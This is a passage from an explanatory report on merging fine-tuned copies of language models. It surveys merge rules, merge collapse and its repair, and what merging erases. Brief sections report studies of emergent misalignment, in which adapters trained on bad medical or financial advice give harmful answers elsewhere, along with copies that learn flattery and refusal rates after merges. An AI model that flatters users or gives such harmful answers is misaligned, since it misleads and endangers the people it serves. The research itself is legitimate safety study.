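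DARE also needs small updates. In the models where it worked, most entries in the updates were below 0.002. Yu and colleagues then tried it on a coding model whose update was much larger because its developers had trained it on another 500 billion tokens. Many entries exceeded 0.01, and dropping 10% of the entries cut the model's HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. A copy that handles 100 million tokens a month would take more than 400 years to process 500 billion, but the size of its update also depends on how often and how fast it trains.

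Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities a model already has. If so, these experiments are less informative about copies that learn facts the shared model never contained, such as how one company organises its invoices.

### Learning the jobs one after another

Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MagMax*, changed the training as well as the merge. Their model learns a series of tasks, starting each one from the weights it had after the last. For every weight, the merge then takes the largest change from the original model, in either direction, that any stage of training produced:

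merged weight = starting weight + λ × (the change with the largest absolute value).

They fixed λ at 0.5. The developer needs to store only the latest model and a running record of the largest changes, however many tasks there are.

Across 14 tests with image classifiers, MagMax averaged 74.5%, while plain averaging and TIES each averaged 71.8%. Most of the benefit came from training the models in sequence. When Marczak and colleagues applied the same selection rule to models that each started from the original weights, accuracy fell to 71.2%, slightly below plain averaging. Training in sequence means the updates conflict on fewer weights, because each stage builds on the last.

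Deployed copies work at the same time, so they can't learn from one another in this way. A developer could replay their logs one copy at a time, but this would be close to retraining on the pooled logs and would require access to all of them. Older methods that limit how much the model changes during training also remain competitive. On a set of images divided by style, such as paintings and quick drawings, one of these methods scored 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for MagMax.

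### How much survives as more copies join

How much of the specialists' performance a merged model keeps depends on the baseline. People who hope to merge a fleet of agents often cite the finding that it keeps a large share. In the tests of TIES, a larger version of CLIP learned the same eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used, and the specialists averaged 94.2%. A plain average of their weights scored 79.6%, or 85% of the specialists' accuracy. But Ilharco and colleagues had measured 64.8% for the same model before it learned any of the tasks, and a model trained on all eight together reached 93.5%. By the earlier formula for the share of the available gain that a merge keeps, averaging kept 52%, adding with a tuned scale kept 69%, and TIES kept 74%.

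Marczak and colleagues tested larger numbers of tasks. They divided photographs of 100 kinds of object into 5, 10, 20 or 50 tasks, so each task covered fewer kinds as the number of tasks grew. The original model scored 66.9% and a model trained on everything scored 90.9%. Each cell below gives the merged model's accuracy, followed by its share of the available gain.

| Tasks merged | Averaging | TIES | MagMax |
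|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.4% (60%) | 81.7% (62%) | 84.2% (72%) |
| 10 | 77.0% (42%) | 77.2% (43%) | 80.4% (56%) |
| 20 | 75.3% (35%) | 74.7% (32%) | 78.5% (48%) |
| 50 | 72.9% (25%) | 73.8% (29%) | 76.8% (41%) |

With 50 tasks, the average lost three-quarters of the gain. Some of that loss may come from the narrower tasks, since a model that sees only two kinds of object learns little about telling all 100 apart. The scales for TIES and MagMax may also have suited the longer series less well, because Marczak and colleagues chose them on the five-task version and used the same ones for the rest.

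The largest recent study of language models seems to show the opposite. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merges of one to nine specialists, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The average loss fell as more specialists joined, following

loss = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*),

where the floor and *A* depend on the size of the model and *b* is small. If *b* is zero, five specialists remove 80% of the loss above the floor that a single specialist has, and nine remove 89%. Larger models had lower floors, and the differences between averaging, adding, TIES and DARE shrank as the models grew. The merges came close to joint training at a tiny fraction of the computing cost.

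The two results are consistent because the researchers tested different things. In their experiments across subjects, Wang, Gu and colleagues scored every merge on all nine subjects. A merge of two specialists was therefore also tested on seven subjects that neither had studied, and adding another specialist filled a gap. Yadav and colleagues scored each merge only on the tasks that had gone into it, and performance fell with every added task under every merging rule. With two tasks, the adding and TIES rules lost almost nothing, while averaging lost 10%. A company that wants to know whether a merge kept what its own agent learned needs the second kind of test.

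In the theory behind the formula, the merged update approaches the mean of all the specialists' updates as more of them join, and the term *A*/*k* measures the error caused by departures from that mean. Averaging removes those departures. In a fleet, they include anything that only one copy learned, so the floor leaves that learning out. The nine specialists probably had a lot in common, too, since five had studied branches of mathematics, three had studied sciences, and DeepSeek-R1 had written all the solutions they trained on.

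He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, used jobs that differ more. They trained forty specialists in following instructions, mathematics, multilingual understanding, programming and safety, starting from eight versions of Llama and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion weights. They compared eight merge rules by the average share of the specialists' performance that each rule kept.

The best results came from Localize-and-Stitch, which finds the small part of each update that its job depends on and copies only that part into the starting model. That part can be as little as 1% of the weights, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Adding and TIES ranked in the middle, and DARE, though newer, ranked below them, especially on larger models. Merging worked better when the starting model was stronger. When the jobs were balanced and did not conflict, however, one model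 trained on all of them still did better on those jobs than a merged model.

Another 2025 paper, *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, also says that current ways of combining updates fall short of the ideal of matching each specialist on its own task. The evidence therefore supports the hope for a handful of jobs and a carefully tuned rule, but not yet for a hundred different jobs.

### What a fleet would have to supply

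Most of these rules need more than the copies' weights, and a fleet may be unable to supply it.

| Rule | What it needs besides the copies' weights | Difficulty for a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Nothing | Dilutes whatever only a few copies learned |
| Greedy soup | A held-out test after each copy is added | 1,000 copies with 1,000 jobs would take a million job tests |
| Adding | The starting weights and held-out examples to set the scale | The examples should cover every job |
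| TIES | The starting weights, a scale and the share of entries to keep | Default settings may not suit hundreds of copies |
| DARE | The starting weights, a drop rate and small updates | Copies that train hard may change too much |
| MagMax | Training in sequence | Copies work at the same time |
| RegMean, which matches the merged model's internal signals to the specialists' | Statistics from each job, as large as the model itself | Another terabyte per copy in the earlier bandwidth example |
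| Localize-and-Stitch | Training examples from each job, 1,000 in MergeBench | Clients may not release them |

Held-out tests are the hardest of these to supply. An agent's work at a law firm produces few questions with known answers, and the firm may refuse to share them. The developer could send several candidate merges to each client, rerun each copy's old tasks there, and collect only the scores. It could also tune on public tasks that resemble the jobs, as He and colleagues did, but a setting that works for public programming problems may not suit one company's codebase.

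Skipping the tests and using a fixed scale is risky. For the smaller CLIP model with eight tasks, Yadav and colleagues tried adding the updates at a scale of 0.4, which earlier work had recommended. The merged model scored 60.4%, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging and 70.1% for adding with a tuned scale. With 100 perpendicular updates, the same 0.4 scale would move the shared model four times as far from its starting weights as any copy had moved.

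## Recognising and repairing a failed merge

In a merging collapse, the merged model performs far worse than the models it was made from, and sometimes worse than the model they all started from. Two papers from 2026 report collapses in models fine-tuned from one base. Developers had expected such models to be safe to merge, because a common starting point usually keeps the loss barrier between copies low. The two papers disagree about the warning signs.

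In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist that came from the same Qwen2.5 base model of 7 billion weights. They averaged the two updates, then halved the result, so each update entered at about a quarter of its strength. The base model and both specialists solved 82% to 84% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, while the merged model solved 23%. In a separate programming test, the base model solved 62.8% of the HumanEval problems and the merged model solved none. Merges like this one wrote runs of zeros, scraps of several languages or empty blocks of code. Applying the full average instead of half raised perplexity from 8.6 to about 460,000.

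### Tasks that fail under every merge rule

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, looked for collapse in merges of eight specialists at a time. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 300 million to 14 billion weights, on eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. For each model, they merged the eight specialists by averaging, by adding scaled updates, with TIES, with DARE, and with SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. They measured the damage to each task as

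loss = (merged model's score / specialist's score) − 1.

Averaged across the eight tasks, the loss was at least 13% for every model and rule, but it varied greatly from task to task. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

| Task | Specialist | Averaging | Adding | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 |
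| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 | 86.2 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 21.1 |

WNLI has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The merged models must have been systematically wrong or failed to answer in the expected form. The identical QQP scores suggest that the models gave the same answer to nearly every question.

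Across all the GLUE merges, the loss depended on the task (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while the merge rule had no significant effect (p = 0.575). Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a public collection of adapters for Mistral-7B. They drew 25 random groups of eight adapters, and in two-thirds of the groups at least one task lost more than 30%. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist.

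Some of this may be ordinary dilution. Cao and colleagues compare the merged model with the specialists but not with the base model, so we can't tell from their figures whether a merge damaged the model or simply lost what a specialist had learned.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

To explain the pattern, Cao and colleagues compared the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. They ran the eight 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 specialists on the same 40 examples, five from each task, and measured the distance between their last-layer hidden states. They then merged all 28 possible pairs. Pairs with closer hidden states lost less when merged, and the link was statistically significant for every merging rule except DARE. Four measures of conflict between the updates, such as how often two specialists pushed a weight in opposite directions, had no significant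 link to the loss under any rule.

Each specialist's average similarity to the others also identified the tasks that degraded most when all eight merged. The reciprocal of that average, used as a difficulty score, was 4.89 for WNLI and 2.51 for QQP, while the other six tasks scored between 1.47 and 1.78. In one group of adapters, a task with a score of 5.05 lost 70.8% under TIES. Replacing it with more compatible tasks limited the worst loss in the group to between 18% and 19%. The score helps a developer who can choose which copies to merge, but a company with an incompatible copy still needs some way to use what that copy learned.

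Cao and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from the fact that if two specialists' hidden states for the same input are 10 units apart, a merged model's hidden state must be at least 5 units from one of them. They also prove an upper limit on the merged model's distance from the specialists, but that proof assumes that averaging weights averages the hidden states, which is not generally true of deep networks. It also assumes that every mixture of the specialists keeps the training loss low, which would rule out most collapses from the start. The evidence for their measure therefore comes from their experiments, which used only 28 pairs built from eight models. They acknowledge that a sample this small could easily have missed a weak link to parameter conflict.

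### A warning score computed from the weights

Lee and colleagues need no examples, only the updates. Suppose *K* copies change one weight by different amounts. Their interference at that weight is the variance of those changes:

interference = average of the squared changes − square of the average change.

The warning score estimates how much disturbance the merge adds to the base model:

score = *c* × √(average interference / *K*).

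Here *c* is the scale the developer applies to the average update, by default 1/*K*. If two copies change a weight by +0.03 and −0.01, the average change is 0.01, the average squared change is 0.0005 and the interference is 0.0004. With *c* at 0.5, the score is 0.0071. If the changes are a tenth as large, +0.003 and −0.001, the score falls to 0.00071, even though the copies disagree in direction just as much.

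Lee and colleagues measured nine merges and placed a threshold of 0.0019 between the harmless and the destructive ones. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 more before evaluating them, and got 12 right. The final analysis covered 22 merges from four model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek), with two to eight specialists each. They called a merge destructive if its perplexity exceeded 100 or if its average on six general tests fell more than 10 points below the base model. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 stayed within a point of the base model or beat it.

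The table lists all seven destructive merges and three of the harmless ones. Scores are in thousandths, so the threshold is 1.9. The last column shows the result of PRISM, the repair method Lee and colleagues propose.

| Merge | Warning score | Base model | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese + medical, 1.5 billion weights | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics + code, 1.5 billion | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
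| Mathematics + code, 7 billion | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Reasoning (R1-Distill) + code, 7 billion | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics grader + code, 7 billion | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Mathematics + finance, 7 billion | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Code + code with instructions, 7 billion | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek mathematics + chat | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
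| Llama reasoning + instructions | 0.09 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Mathematics + code + instructions, 7 billion | 0.04 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 68.1 |

The score flagged five destructive merges, in which the plain average fell 14.4 to 20.3 points below the base model, and raised no false alarms. It missed two others, including the merge of a code model with its instruction-tuned sibling. Copies that make nearly the same change have almost no interference, however large the change is. For example, if both raise a weight by 0.03, the interference is zero. A simpler statistic, which uses the average squared change instead of the variance, separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases. Its smallest value for a destructive merge was 21 times its largest value for a harmless one. That statistic has not been tested on predictions made in advance, so a developer should compute both.

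All seven destructive merges came from the Qwen2.5 family, and five included a code specialist. Lee and colleagues computed scores for another 28 public pairs without a code specialist, and all were below half the threshold. Collapse may therefore be uncommon among typical public models, but there is little evidence for the threshold outside Qwen2.5.

### How much training leads to collapse

Lee and colleagues also caused a collapse deliberately. They continued training two copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them was still harmless. The score had grown roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, and at that rate it would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion. The researchers instead trained both copies for about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy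 improved in its own field, but merging them became destructive.

At 100 million tokens a month, a deployed copy would need more than six years to read 7.5 billion tokens. At the higher learning rate, the two phases together would take less than two years, and a copy that started at that rate might get there sooner. The learning rate could therefore matter more than how many months a copy works alone.

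*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that longer training worsened the results of every merging rule except plain averaging, in merges of image specialists and of small language models. Kozodoi and colleagues, who found nearly the reverse, suggest that their higher-rank adapters and larger models may explain the difference.

The sharp divide between harmless and destructive merges may come from the shape of the loss around a large model. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed models' weights in random directions and retested them. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance, then fell rapidly. This safe region, or basin, was wider in larger models, and in Llama and Qwen it was narrower for coding than for basic language ability. But in the most damaging directions, even a small step destroyed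 the model's abilities. Fine-tuning updates were more damaging than random changes but less damaging than these worst cases.

The divide is less sharp when a developer varies the scale of a single merge. Lee and colleagues' plain average of the 7-billion-weight mathematics and code specialists scored 63.4 at a scale of 0.3, 49.5 at 0.5 and 35.1 at 0.7, while the base model scored 68.1. Merges with moderate damage exist, but the 22 configurations happened to include none.

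### Whether the weights can predict a collapse

The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since neither supports using sign conflicts as a warning. Lee and colleagues found that measures of disagreement in direction were misleading, because destructive merges often had less of it than harmless ones. The four parameter measures that Cao and colleagues tested are all ratios or angles, so they did not test the size of the updates.

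The papers also define failure differently. A merge that returns a model exactly to its base is harmless by Lee's definition, but by Cao's it is a severe loss on any task where the specialist had improved greatly. The choice of tests adds to this difference. Cao and colleagues tested the narrow tasks that the specialists had learned, while Lee and colleagues mainly used six general tests, on which some specialists were already worse than the base. These differences could explain most of the disagreement, but neither team applied the other's measure to its own merges.

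A third study supports parts of both views. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, merged all 190 pairs of 20 image specialists under five rules and tested how well 28 measurements predicted the results. The most consistent predictor of a poor merge was a large distance between the two models' gradients on a few examples. A larger distance between the models' updates also predicted worse merges under every rule. For two copies, Lee's interference at each weight is exactly a quarter of the squared difference between their updates, so this result supports a score that depends on size. Comparing the models' internal signals, as Cao and colleagues did, added almost nothing for one image network but helped more for the other.

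Even with all 28 measurements, the correlation between predicted and actual results on unseen tasks was only 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the rule and the network. A developer can use such predictions to decide which merges to inspect first, but still has to build and test them.

### Repairing a merge with PRISM

PRISM keeps only the strongest parts of the average update, and weakens even those. Lee and colleagues describe these steps:

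1. Take each specialist's update, but only for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Leave the attention layers at their base values.
2. Shrink every update to the length of the shortest one, then average them.
3. Compute the interference in each layer, and the share of it that comes from specialists pushing weights in opposite directions. If that share is under 10% across the model, stop and use the plain average.
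4. Otherwise, set a threshold for each layer equal to the square root of its interference times √(2 ln *n*), where *n* is the number of weights merged in that layer. Move every averaged change toward zero by that amount, and set it to zero if it is smaller than the threshold.
5. If fewer than 0.1% of the changes in a weight matrix survive, lower the threshold until about that many do.
6. Multiply the result by *c* and add it to the base model.

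For example, a layer with 100 million merged weights and an interference of 0.000001 has a threshold of about 0.0061. An averaged change of 0.008 becomes 0.0019, and a change of 0.005 becomes zero. The merged mathematics and code model scored 67.8 on the six tests when Lee and colleagues reduced the surviving changes in this way, and 63.4 when they kept them at full size.

The stopping rule in step 3 protects knowledge that only one specialist has, since a weight that one copy changed and the others left alone does not count as a conflict. The rule also prevented PRISM from repairing the two destructive merges that the warning score had missed, so PRISM returned the plain average for both.

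In the main experiment, interference had little influence on the final threshold. The 0.1% minimum in step 5 applied in every layer, so doubling or tripling the original threshold produced identical weights. PRISM mostly selected the largest 0.1% of the averaged changes and reduced them. The resulting update was 2.2% as long as the plain average.

### What the repaired model still knows

An update that small can hold little of the specialists' skills. Lee and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight merges on problems that require written solutions, and the table gives the percentage solved. The last two rows use instruction-tuned specialists.

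| Test | Base model | Mathematics specialist | Code specialist | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.8 | 83.8 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 82.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 38.2 | 53.6 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.7 | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 51.2 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 63.8 | 56.2 | 68.4 | 27.4 | 62.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval), instruction-tuned | 57.3 | 48.8 | 81.7 | 11.6 | 48.8 |
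| Programming (MBPP), instruction-tuned | 63.4 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 34.8 | 63.4 |

PRISM prevented most of the damage, but on these tests it kept none of the specialists' gains. On the harder problems, the mathematics specialist scored 15.4 points above the base model, while the repaired merge scored 8 points below it. On HumanEval, the instruction-tuned code specialist scored 24.4 points above the base model, and the repaired merge scored 8.5 points below it.

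PRISM did better under a different way of running the coding tests, beating the base model on all four measures by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The largest gain is about five more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the code specialist itself was only 1.8 points ahead of the base model on that test.

The six-test average makes the repair look better than it is. Both original specialists scored below the base model on it (61.5 and 64.8 against 68.0), so returning to the base raises the average. Lee and colleagues also shrank the entire plain average to the length of PRISM's update, without selecting weights, and the result scored 68.1. A greedy soup, which tests each specialist before adding it, rejected both and returned the base model, with no loss in performance.

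For deployed copies, the base model would be the shared model from before the merge. PRISM would protect that model but discard most of what the copies had recently learned. A developer could do the same by cancelling the merge. PRISM can also lower the score of a merge that would have worked. On the Llama merge it scored 59.6, while the plain average scored 62.6. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend it only above the warning threshold.

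### A sequence of checks

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends comparing internal representations first, then watching for sign conflicts, choosing diagnostics to suit the merge rule, and finally testing combined skills. The later results from Lee and colleagues suggest replacing the sign-conflict check with one based on size. For a fleet of copies, the sequence could be:

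1. **Compare representations.** Run every copy on the same small set of examples from all the jobs, and look for copies whose hidden states are far from the rest. Cao's similarity scale always gives the most distant pair a zero, even in a compatible group, so the developer needs results from earlier successful merges for comparison.
2. **Compute the interference score and the total size of the updates.** For two copies with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes of processor time. A low score in a large fleet means little, because the default scale shrinks as copies join. A thousand copies with the same interference as the mathematics and code specialists would score about 11,000 times lower than the pair did, mainly because the merge would contain almost nothing from any one of them.
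3. **Test every job.** Build the merge privately and compare it, job by job, with the copies and the old shared model. Safety behaviour needs its own test. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged 4-billion-weight specialists at their ideal training length, the merged model refused 53.5% of harmful requests under TIES but only 25.5% under plain averaging. Choosing specialists by accuracy can also leave out the one that learned to refuse.
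4. **Test combinations of skills.** The survey reports that the gains from many merge methods shrink or vanish when a test needs several skills at once. One such test could ask the merged agent to write a program that applies a client's filing rules, if one copy learned the rules and another learned the programming language.
5. **Release to a few copies and keep a way back.** The developer should store the old shared model and every copy's update until the new model has passed a period of real use.

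If a merge fails one of the first two checks, the developer can merge earlier next time, lower the scale, leave out the incompatible copy, or use distillation to transfer what that copy learned. If the merged model fails a later check, the developer should restore the old model.

Restoring the earlier model also means undoing anything that the merge changed outside the weights. With DiLoCo, for instance, the developer must restore the earlier momentum total. It is harder to recover what copies learned after starting from the bad model. Their updates are changes to that model, so adding them to the old one would create a combination nobody has tested. The developer could still train the restored model on their logs.

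## Measuring what a merge erases

Even a test of every job can miss suppression if no question requires the lost knowledge. Researchers study suppression directly by planting a piece of knowledge in some models, merging them with others and checking what remains of it.

### Shared and unshared knowledge

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They inserted artificial marker words into about a sixth of the training reviews and labelled those reviews by a rule about the markers, such as which of two markers came first. All the copies learned to judge reviews, and each also learned a different rule, or shortcut.

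Interpolating between two such copies kept accuracy on ordinary reviews steady, but near the midpoint both shortcuts disappeared. When two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the mixture kept the shared one, slightly weakened, and lost the others. An average of six copies with six different shortcuts lost nearly all of them and was more accurate on ordinary reviews than the single copies. By contrast, one model trained on all the copies' data lost only a few of the shortcuts.

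Zaman and colleagues measured forgetting more finely with GPT-2. They trained each copy on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which every copy saw, and went through them ten times so that the copies memorised them. They then compared each model's loss on an article with the original GPT-2's:

ratio = exp(model's loss − original GPT-2's loss).

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the article no better than GPT-2 did before the extra training, and a lower ratio means more memorisation.

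| Copies averaged | Articles only one copy saw | Articles every copy saw | One model trained on all the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 0.217 | 0.218 | – |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.233 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.238 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 0.240 | 0.353 |

Converting the ratios back to losses shows that the average of two copies kept about 47% of the improvement that one copy had made on its own articles, the average of three kept 28%, and the average of four kept 18%. Simple dilution would leave 50%, 33% and 25%, so averaging erased slightly more than dilution alone would. On the articles that every copy saw, the averages kept about 95% of the improvement.

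### When forgetting is useful

Merging can usefully erase biases that copies learn. Zaman and colleagues trained one BERT model on tweets in which men had written 80% of the positive examples and women 80% of the negative ones. They trained a second on tweets with the same imbalance between young and old authors. Each model learned to use the author's group to predict the label. The researchers measured this bias as the difference in how often a model gave each label to the two groups. Averaging the models cut the bias from 0.185 to 0.063 for age and from 0.122 to 0.047 for gender, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. A related measure of age bias fell by 68%.

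This works only when the models have different biases. If every copy in a fleet has dealt with customers who reward flattery, the average will keep the flattery, just as it keeps skills the copies share.

Merging can also help with privacy by diluting text that only one copy memorised. *PatientDx* (2025) reports that a merged medical model with 8 billion weights contained less information about its training data than fine-tuned alternatives did. But after a four-way merge, GPT-2 still predicted one copy's articles better than the original model did, so a developer can't rely on averaging to remove a client's secrets. Averaging that does remove them will probably remove the client's filing rules too, because it treats both alike.

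### Tests on larger models

Similar tests since 2025 have mostly agreed with these results. In *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures with a small coloured or speckled patch in the corner that gave away the class. Merging two models preserved a cue that both had learned but quickly erased one that only one of them had learned. The loss was most abrupt when the models had trained in parallel, as deployed copies would.

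Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used existing adapters for language models of 8 and 14 billion weights. Some adapters had learned to give bad medical advice, and others risky financial advice. Both kinds of training have the same side effect, called emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers merged these adapters with each other or with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size, and measured how much of the side effect remained.

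| Weight on the first adapter | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | Qwen2.5-14B, partner with the same trait | Llama-3.1-8B, partner with the same trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

At an equal mix, the trait almost disappeared if only one parent had it and almost fully survived if both did. The loss with one parent is much steeper than in GPT-2, where an equal mix of two copies kept nearly half of what one had memorised. The steepness also depends on what the developer measures. The bad medical advice that the Qwen adapter had learned directly faded more slowly than its side effect. At 60% weight, the merge kept 37% of the advice but only 10% of the side effect.

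In a smaller comparison on Qwen at 90% weight, plain mixing kept 85% of the side effect and DARE kept 86%, but TIES kept only 48%. This was unexpected because TIES is supposed to protect large changes that only one copy made, so a developer should test that protection before relying on it. The merge rule hardly mattered in *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), which trained a separate adapter on each document and merged the five most relevant ones for every question. Four merge rules came within about a point of one another on each dataset, and the paper attributes the failure to combining separately trained adapters at all.

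Merging can also miss abilities that come from learning two things together. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that answer questions about another model's internal signals, testing whether they could recover a secret word the other model was hiding. A model trained on two kinds of question at once found the word 23.7% of the time. Models trained on only one kind found it at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those models at most 12.6%. The best mixture of their updates reproduced only 37% of the jointly trained update, measured by squared length. Pooled retraining might therefore teach the shared model things that none of the copies had learned.

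### Which facts disappear first

A merge loses some facts much more easily than others. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Will it Merge?* with Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights. They started with 1,931 multiple-choice questions and dropped the 1,107 that the model already answered correctly. For each remaining question, they trained an adapter on a Wikipedia page about its subject, and in 639 cases the model then answered correctly. They merged each of these 639 adapters with random groups of others, typically 50 at a time, and recorded how often the right answer survived.

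The best predictor of whether a correction survived was how much probability the original model had given the right answer compared with its most probable wrong one. If the right answer was nearly as probable, the correction usually survived. The size of the adapter's update and the length of its training text predicted little.

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose the shared model scores a wrong answer 4 points above the right one, and learning the fact raises the right answer's score by 10 points. If merging multiplies that gain by the share of copies that learned the fact, the merged model answers correctly only when more than 40% of them did. If the wrong answer led by half a point, more than 5% would be enough. A client's private filing rules are likely to be among the first things lost, because the shared model has never seen anything like them.

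Rahamim and colleagues also found that the most durable facts survived equally well whatever they were merged with. That may not hold for broader behaviour. When Zhou and Rodolà merged without rescaling the partner adapter, one strongly aligned partner removed both the narrow and the broad harm with only 10% of the merge weight.

One remedy is to give more weight to copies whose tasks the old shared model did badly. In a trial with four tasks, Rahamim and colleagues found that this preserved more of the gains on the two weakest tasks, with little or no loss on the others.

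A merge can even erase skills that none of the copies were working on. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) tuned the scales of a merge of Qwen3-1.7B specialists to suit their target tasks. The merged model's score on MBPP, a programming test outside those tasks, fell to 21.7%. Further training from the same merged model raised it to 50.0%, about the level of the original model. In experiments by He and colleagues, merges with larger scales forgot more of the starting model's general knowledge, although merging forgot less than training one model on all the tasks. Averaging with an older model does not always restore what was lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that mixing Qwen2.5's base model with its coding version did not reduce what the coding version had forgotten.

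### Copies with unusual data

Federated learning has a similar problem, because a phone with little data, or unusual data, hardly affects the average. Some phones also report less often than others. Standard federated averaging assumes that every phone takes part or that the server samples them evenly, but *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) points out that participation often depends on battery level, connection and usage. An agent on a client's isolated network would also have less influence on the shared model, no matter how valuable its lessons were.

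*Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) proposes a model that does well on any mixture of the clients' data, even if the mixture comes entirely from the client with the worst results. If *Lₖ*(*w*) is client *k*'s loss, the server looks for the weights *w* that minimise the largest value of

Σ λₖ*Lₖ*(*w*),

where the shares λₖ can be any numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1. The largest value comes from putting the whole share on the client with the highest loss, so the method minimises the worst client's loss.

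A milder method, q-fair federated learning, comes from *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019). It raises each client's loss to the power *q* + 1 before averaging, which gives badly served clients more influence. With *q* = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as *q* grows it approaches the agnostic method. In the earlier example of two copies that share one weight, the methods would settle at these points:

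| Aim | Shared weight | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 9.00 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| q-fair, *q* = 1 | 8.12 | 33.0 | 15.9 | 49 |
| Agnostic | 7.50 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 56 |

The fairer results have a higher total loss here because a single weight can't suit both jobs. A large network has more weights to fit both, and in the q-fair experiments accuracy rose on the worst 10% of devices while the average did not fall.

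These methods have drawbacks for a fleet of agents. The copy with the highest loss may just have the hardest job, or bad data, but it would still have the most influence on the shared model. Filters that discard outlying updates can instead discard those of an honest copy with an unusual job. The agnostic method's guarantee is also weak when any client has few examples, so *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) treats groups of clients as the units to protect. A developer could group copies by profession, but the one law firm with strange filing rules would then be a small part of the legal group. Even if a copy had its own group, the merge could erase a fact that seldom affects that copy's loss.

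Another approach merges most of the copies' layers but lets each copy keep its own final layer or adapter, which the server never averages. In the two-copy example, suppose each copy could add a private number to the shared weight of 9. Copy A would add −9 and copy B +1, and both losses would fall to 0. Each client's own agent would keep its rare learning, but that learning would never reach the shared model, so a new copy that starts from the shared weight would get neither number.

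### Pulling copies partly together

Copies don't have to give up all their differences at each merge. In *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023) trained groups of two to ten image networks on the same pictures, but in different orders and with different alterations. After every ten training steps, each network moved slightly toward the group's average:

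new weights = 0.99 × own weights + 0.01 × average weights.

The researchers fully averaged the networks only at the end. They compared this with a version that replaced every network with the average once every few passes through the data, much as in federated averaging. The table gives accuracy on two sets of photographs. The second column shows the accuracy from averaging all the independent networks' answers to each question.

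| Test | Independent networks answering together | Best independent network | Partial pull, then one average | Full replacement, then one average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 networks (ResNet-18) | 84.3% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, 3 networks (ResNet-50) | 78.7% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 77.7% |

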